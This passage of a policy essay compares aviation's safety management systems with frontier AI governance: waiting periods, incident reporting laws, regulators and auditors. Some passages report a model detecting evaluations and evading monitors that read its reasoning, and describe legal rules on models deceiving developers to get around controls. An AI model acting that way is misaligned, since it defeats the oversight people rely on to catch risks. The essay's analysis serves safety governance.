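In November 2026, Amodei announced a measure of this kind. It applies when a developer starts using a new model to help build the next one, a change that customers never see. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. He proposes a legal waiting period for the whole industry of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

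Critics have mostly asked how much the wait would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of AI-driven self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic, and the six waits would then total twelve weeks.

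Under an SMS, what the company does during the wait would matter more than how long it lasts. The commitment has a clear trigger and a fixed period, so an outsider with access to the company could easily check whether Anthropic kept it. But the passage that Häggström quotes includes no assessment during the 14 days and no condition for extending them. An airline that left a new type of aircraft in the hangar for two weeks without inspecting it would not have managed the risks of introducing it. Anthropic may well test its models during the wait, but for the wait to serve as management of change, the company would need to say what staff must examine and who decides that the model is ready.

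### Uber's self-driving unit

A company developing AI has already received a recommendation to adopt an SMS with all four components. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at a phone.

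In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no manager dedicated to safety and no formal safety plan. It could check on operators by reviewing recordings from inside the cars but rarely did. A few months before the crash, it also cut each car's crew from two people to one. Management of change would have required someone to identify the risks that the second person had been reducing.

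The NTSB recommended that Uber complete an SMS for its tests with at least ICAO's four components. Uber had already started developing an SMS. It had suspended its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car and closer monitoring of the operators. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, so there was little time to see whether the new system prevented accidents.

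The Uber case is good evidence that a well-funded AI company can lack the most basic parts of safety management. It is weaker evidence that an SMS would be enough for a frontier developer, because Uber already knew that a car can hit a pedestrian, whereas a frontier developer may not know in advance what its model could do wrong.

### Would safety management become symbolic?

This difference leads to the objection that safety culture and checklists suit well-understood work, such as routine engine maintenance, but AI researchers often don't know what their next model will be able to do. On this view, researchers would fill in forms about hazards they cannot yet describe, managers would sign them, and people at the company would think it was safer than it was.

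Barkett and colleagues give this worry some historical support, arguing that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it gradually gave more authority to the flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, engineers had seen damaged booster seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. An AI developer could likewise find new releases easier to approve after earlier ones passed without incident.

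The objection is right about some parts of an SMS. A risk matrix depends on experience with similar events, and a checklist depends on knowing the steps. But other parts do not require the work to be routine. An accountable executive has to answer for a release even if it is unlike any before it, and management of change is meant for things the company has not done before. Protection for people who report mistakes may matter even more in research, because nobody yet knows which mistakes are serious.

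Barkett and colleagues would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing, and would send those objections to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release a model. This would have helped the Washington controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route. The same process works equally well for a hazard nobody has seen before.

They also want safety staff to be able to stop a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. ICAO's experts, by contrast, treat accepting risk as a business decision for executives. That is easier to defend at an airline, where executives decide within limits that a government enforces. The case for a veto is stronger at a developer with few such limits, but a veto also gives the executive an excuse, because he or she can later say that the safety team cleared the model. One compromise would let the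 executive overrule the safety staff only in writing, with a copy to the board. The executive would still answer for the release, and the objection would be on record.

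## What does aviation's system rely on that frontier AI lacks?

An airline's SMS relies on decades of accident data, hazards that engineers mostly understand, staff who report their mistakes and a regulator that can ground aircraft. Frontier AI developers have much less of each.

### Estimating risk without accidents

If no failures occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The true rate could be higher, but the chance of seeing no failures would then be less than 5%.

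If a kind of accident happened on none of the 38 million scheduled airline flights in 2025, the upper bound on its risk is about one in 13 million flights. For a developer that has released 50 models without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 6% per release, or about one in 17. The true risk may be far lower, but 50 releases are too few to establish that. In an example invented by Campos and colleagues, the risk of $500 million in damage stays below 1% a year. Confirming that by counting would take 300 years without such damage.

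Even the 6% is too generous, because releases are not repeated trials of one system. Most flights use aircraft types that have flown many times before, but a new model usually has more abilities than the last one and different safeguards. The fact that nobody built a weapon with an older model that couldn't help them is therefore weak evidence that a new model is safe. Harm may also come long after release, so a model with a clean record could still cause it later.

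A developer could instead count conversations, of which it has billions. This works for common problems such as wrong answers but works badly for attacks, because someone who finds a way past the safeguards can reuse and share it, and a billion harmless conversations don't make that less likely.

Aviation engineers calculate the rates of very rare failures from the failure rates of parts, which they can test separately. Counting the failures themselves would take too long. To confirm that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, airlines would need to fly three billion hours without one, which would take all the world's airlines about forty years if flights average two hours. Nobody can yet do this calculation for an AI model, because it has no parts with known failure rates.

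Risk analysts can work with less data by using structured expert judgement, in which experts estimate probabilities separately, explain their reasoning and revise their answers. Some methods give more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. For AI catastrophes, those questions have to come from other subjects, and someone who predicts test scores well may predict attacks badly. The estimates can still help a developer rank its hazards, and they show where experts disagree. If one expert puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, the executive responsible for accepting that risk should see both estimates.

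Near misses can also partly substitute for accident data when accidents are few, as they could have before the Washington collision. For AI, a near miss might be a user who gets past a model's safeguards before the developer closes the account. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that relies on monitoring software alone would probably overlook many near misses too.

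A developer can use these methods together to decide which risks to work on first, but they don't reliably distinguish a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk. A decision to release may depend on that difference.

### How the hazards differ

An aviation authority approves an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and engineers know most of the ways the aircraft can fail. Engines stop, metal cracks and sensors give false readings. New kinds of failure still occur, but investigators can usually trace them to a part, a procedure or a decision.

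Some people also try to use frontier models to cause harm. Airlines face deliberate attacks too, but ICAO covers hijacking and sabotage mainly in a separate Annex on security, and an SMS deals mostly with accidents. A frontier AI developer can't separate the two so easily, because misuse is one of its main hazards. Misuse also makes the probability of harm harder to estimate, because attackers look for another way in when a developer blocks the one they were using, whereas a crosswind doesn't change when an airline trains its pilots for it.

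Models can also have abilities that their developers didn't foresee. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But it acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it use more computation on each answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that legal thresholds based on computing power don't include this added computation, because they count only what a developer uses in training.

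Testing is also less reliable for frontier AI than for aircraft. A wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

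Pilots are a closer comparison to AI models because they may fly more carefully with an inspector in the cockpit. Airlines therefore also study flight recorder data from ordinary flights. A developer can similarly monitor how its model behaves in ordinary use, but by then the model could already do harm.

### Reporting incidents

Ansari summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to bring two aviation practices to AI. Lawmakers would separate incident reports from liability and create independent investigators.

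People who fear punishment keep quiet, which is the reason for Annex 19's protections and also for separating learning from accountability. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine US industries. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold someone accountable, because the two goals call for opposite designs, and they suggest a separate system for each. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. In AI, uncertainty about liability already discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

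Independent investigators matter because an incident report only begins the work of finding out what happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts aviation, where specialists investigate accidents at length, with public AI incident databases, which have no such investigators. These databases depend heavily on news stories and volunteers, who can rarely see a company's records.

Victims may object that protecting reports takes away evidence they need in court. The usual answer in aviation is that the law protects the report but still lets victims prove the facts with other evidence, such as wreckage and witnesses. After an AI incident, though, nearly all the evidence may be in the developer's own logs. Protecting reports would therefore be much easier to defend if independent investigators could also demand those logs and publish what they found.

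Current laws only partly fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets out how. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The company must later add a root cause analysis and any patterns its monitoring found that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, but it need not report a near miss that leads to nothing worse.

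California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues explain that most of the incidents it covers involve actual harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

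The table applies these definitions to four invented events in which nobody is hurt. The answers are based on a plain reading of the rules, which a regulator or court might interpret differently.

| Event | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, the files needed to run it | Report within five days | No report |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's systems | Probably report within five days | Report only if it also deceived its developer as described above |
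| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | No report unless serious harm follows | Report if catastrophic risk rises materially |
| An engineer leaves a safety filter off for a day, and nobody exploits it | No report | No report |

An airline would want to hear about the last event most of all, because it can fix the cause cheaply.

The rules also offer a different kind of protection from aviation's. In the EU, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps the company, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report infringements. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* notes that California's law includes whistleblower protections. In New York, employees can at least rely on the state's general whistleblower law. These rules protect someone who exposes a danger or a breach of the law. Annex 19 also tries to assure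 pilots that nobody will use an honest report of their own mistakes against them, and none of these rules gives that assurance to the engineer who left the filter off.

Some harms never appear as an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested reporting criteria on ten cases and found that current rules, which assess incidents one at a time, miss harm that builds up across many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but no single conversation would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies monitor the rate of such harms and escalate when it changes abnormally. Airlines already do something similar when they set alert levels for their safety performance indicators.

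Few governments are ready to receive near-miss reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Who acts as the regulator?

Annex 19's eight critical elements of oversight require, among other things, enough qualified inspectors, a law that gives them access, approval before operation, continued surveillance, and enforcement. The EU comes closest on legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and impose fines. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

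The US federal government has less AI law but sometimes exercises more control. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

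Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, nevertheless claimed in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI made the claim in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation. The blueprint's executive summary gives no examples.

Two cases from June are well documented. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5, while Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 administration-approved customers at the administration's request. AsiaOne quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint: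 "No law. No process. No oversight."

In July, two anonymous sources told CNBC that the Trump administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it does not provide approvals for releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

ARI is right about the criteria. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its testing framework, but it did not disclose the text or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents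 to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement to do so.

The claim that the government is "regularly preventing" releases is harder to support. Two cases in one month and an anonymously sourced report show that the government can restrict a release when it wants to, but not that it does so routinely, and OpenAI's model was restricted rather than stopped. The missing criteria matter more to the comparison with aviation than the number of cases, because an aircraft manufacturer can read the certification rules before it designs anything and challenge a decision that departs from them.

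The government's inspectors are also not independent enough. The Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A regulator that answers to politicians case by case may be too strict with one company and too lenient with another.

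### The Accord and the assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House Accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to its first deadlines in December. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee.

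These are recognisably parts of an SMS, and they are due soon. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so an auditor can find that a company broke its own rules but may have no basis for saying that the rules are too weak.

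Surveillance has advanced further through private agreements. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

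Such assessors may see more of a developer's daily work than a visiting government inspector would. They could notice, for example, that a team skipped a test to meet a release date. But they are there because the company invited them, and they have no legal power to stop a release.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system of private auditors, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any important deception by the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judges the top two not yet feasible. It also proposes accreditation for auditors, a body to oversee them, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.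 An audit's findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, which could be within days of a change to the model.

ARI's blueprint would supply most of what the Accord leaves out. Federal examiners would do all the auditing at first, because there is no healthy market of private auditors, and accredited private firms could join later. The government would set minimum standards and could order a halt to a dangerous activity in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

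The two proposals disagree about which weakness is worse. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the necessary expertise and speed, while ARI worries about letting developers choose their auditors. Aviation has this problem too, since the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for some certification work, partly because they know the aircraft best.

### What can start now?

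Defenders of the aviation model can reply that aviation also took decades to build its data and regulators. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, and ICAO adopted Annex 19 only in 2013. ICAO has dropped governments' duty to declare an acceptable level of safety performance, partly because they found it so hard. If airlines had waited for good data before managing risk, they would have had less data to learn from.

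Aviation learned much of what it knows from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people in the air, while the worst AI accidents could be far larger. Aircraft types also stay in service for decades, so the lessons of one accident apply to thousands of later flights, but an AI developer may have replaced its model before anyone finishes investigating what went wrong.

Still, much of an SMS needs neither accident statistics nor a regulator. A developer can keep a register of hazards that gives probabilities as ranges, name an accountable executive, review each change before making it and start counting near misses. It can also promise its staff that it won't punish honest mistakes, but only lawmakers can guarantee that a court won't demand their reports.

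A regulator could also start work without good probability estimates. Its inspectors could check whether a developer finished the tests it had promised and whether anyone acted on the results. It would be harder for them to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. They would need either better data or a published rule on how to decide without it.
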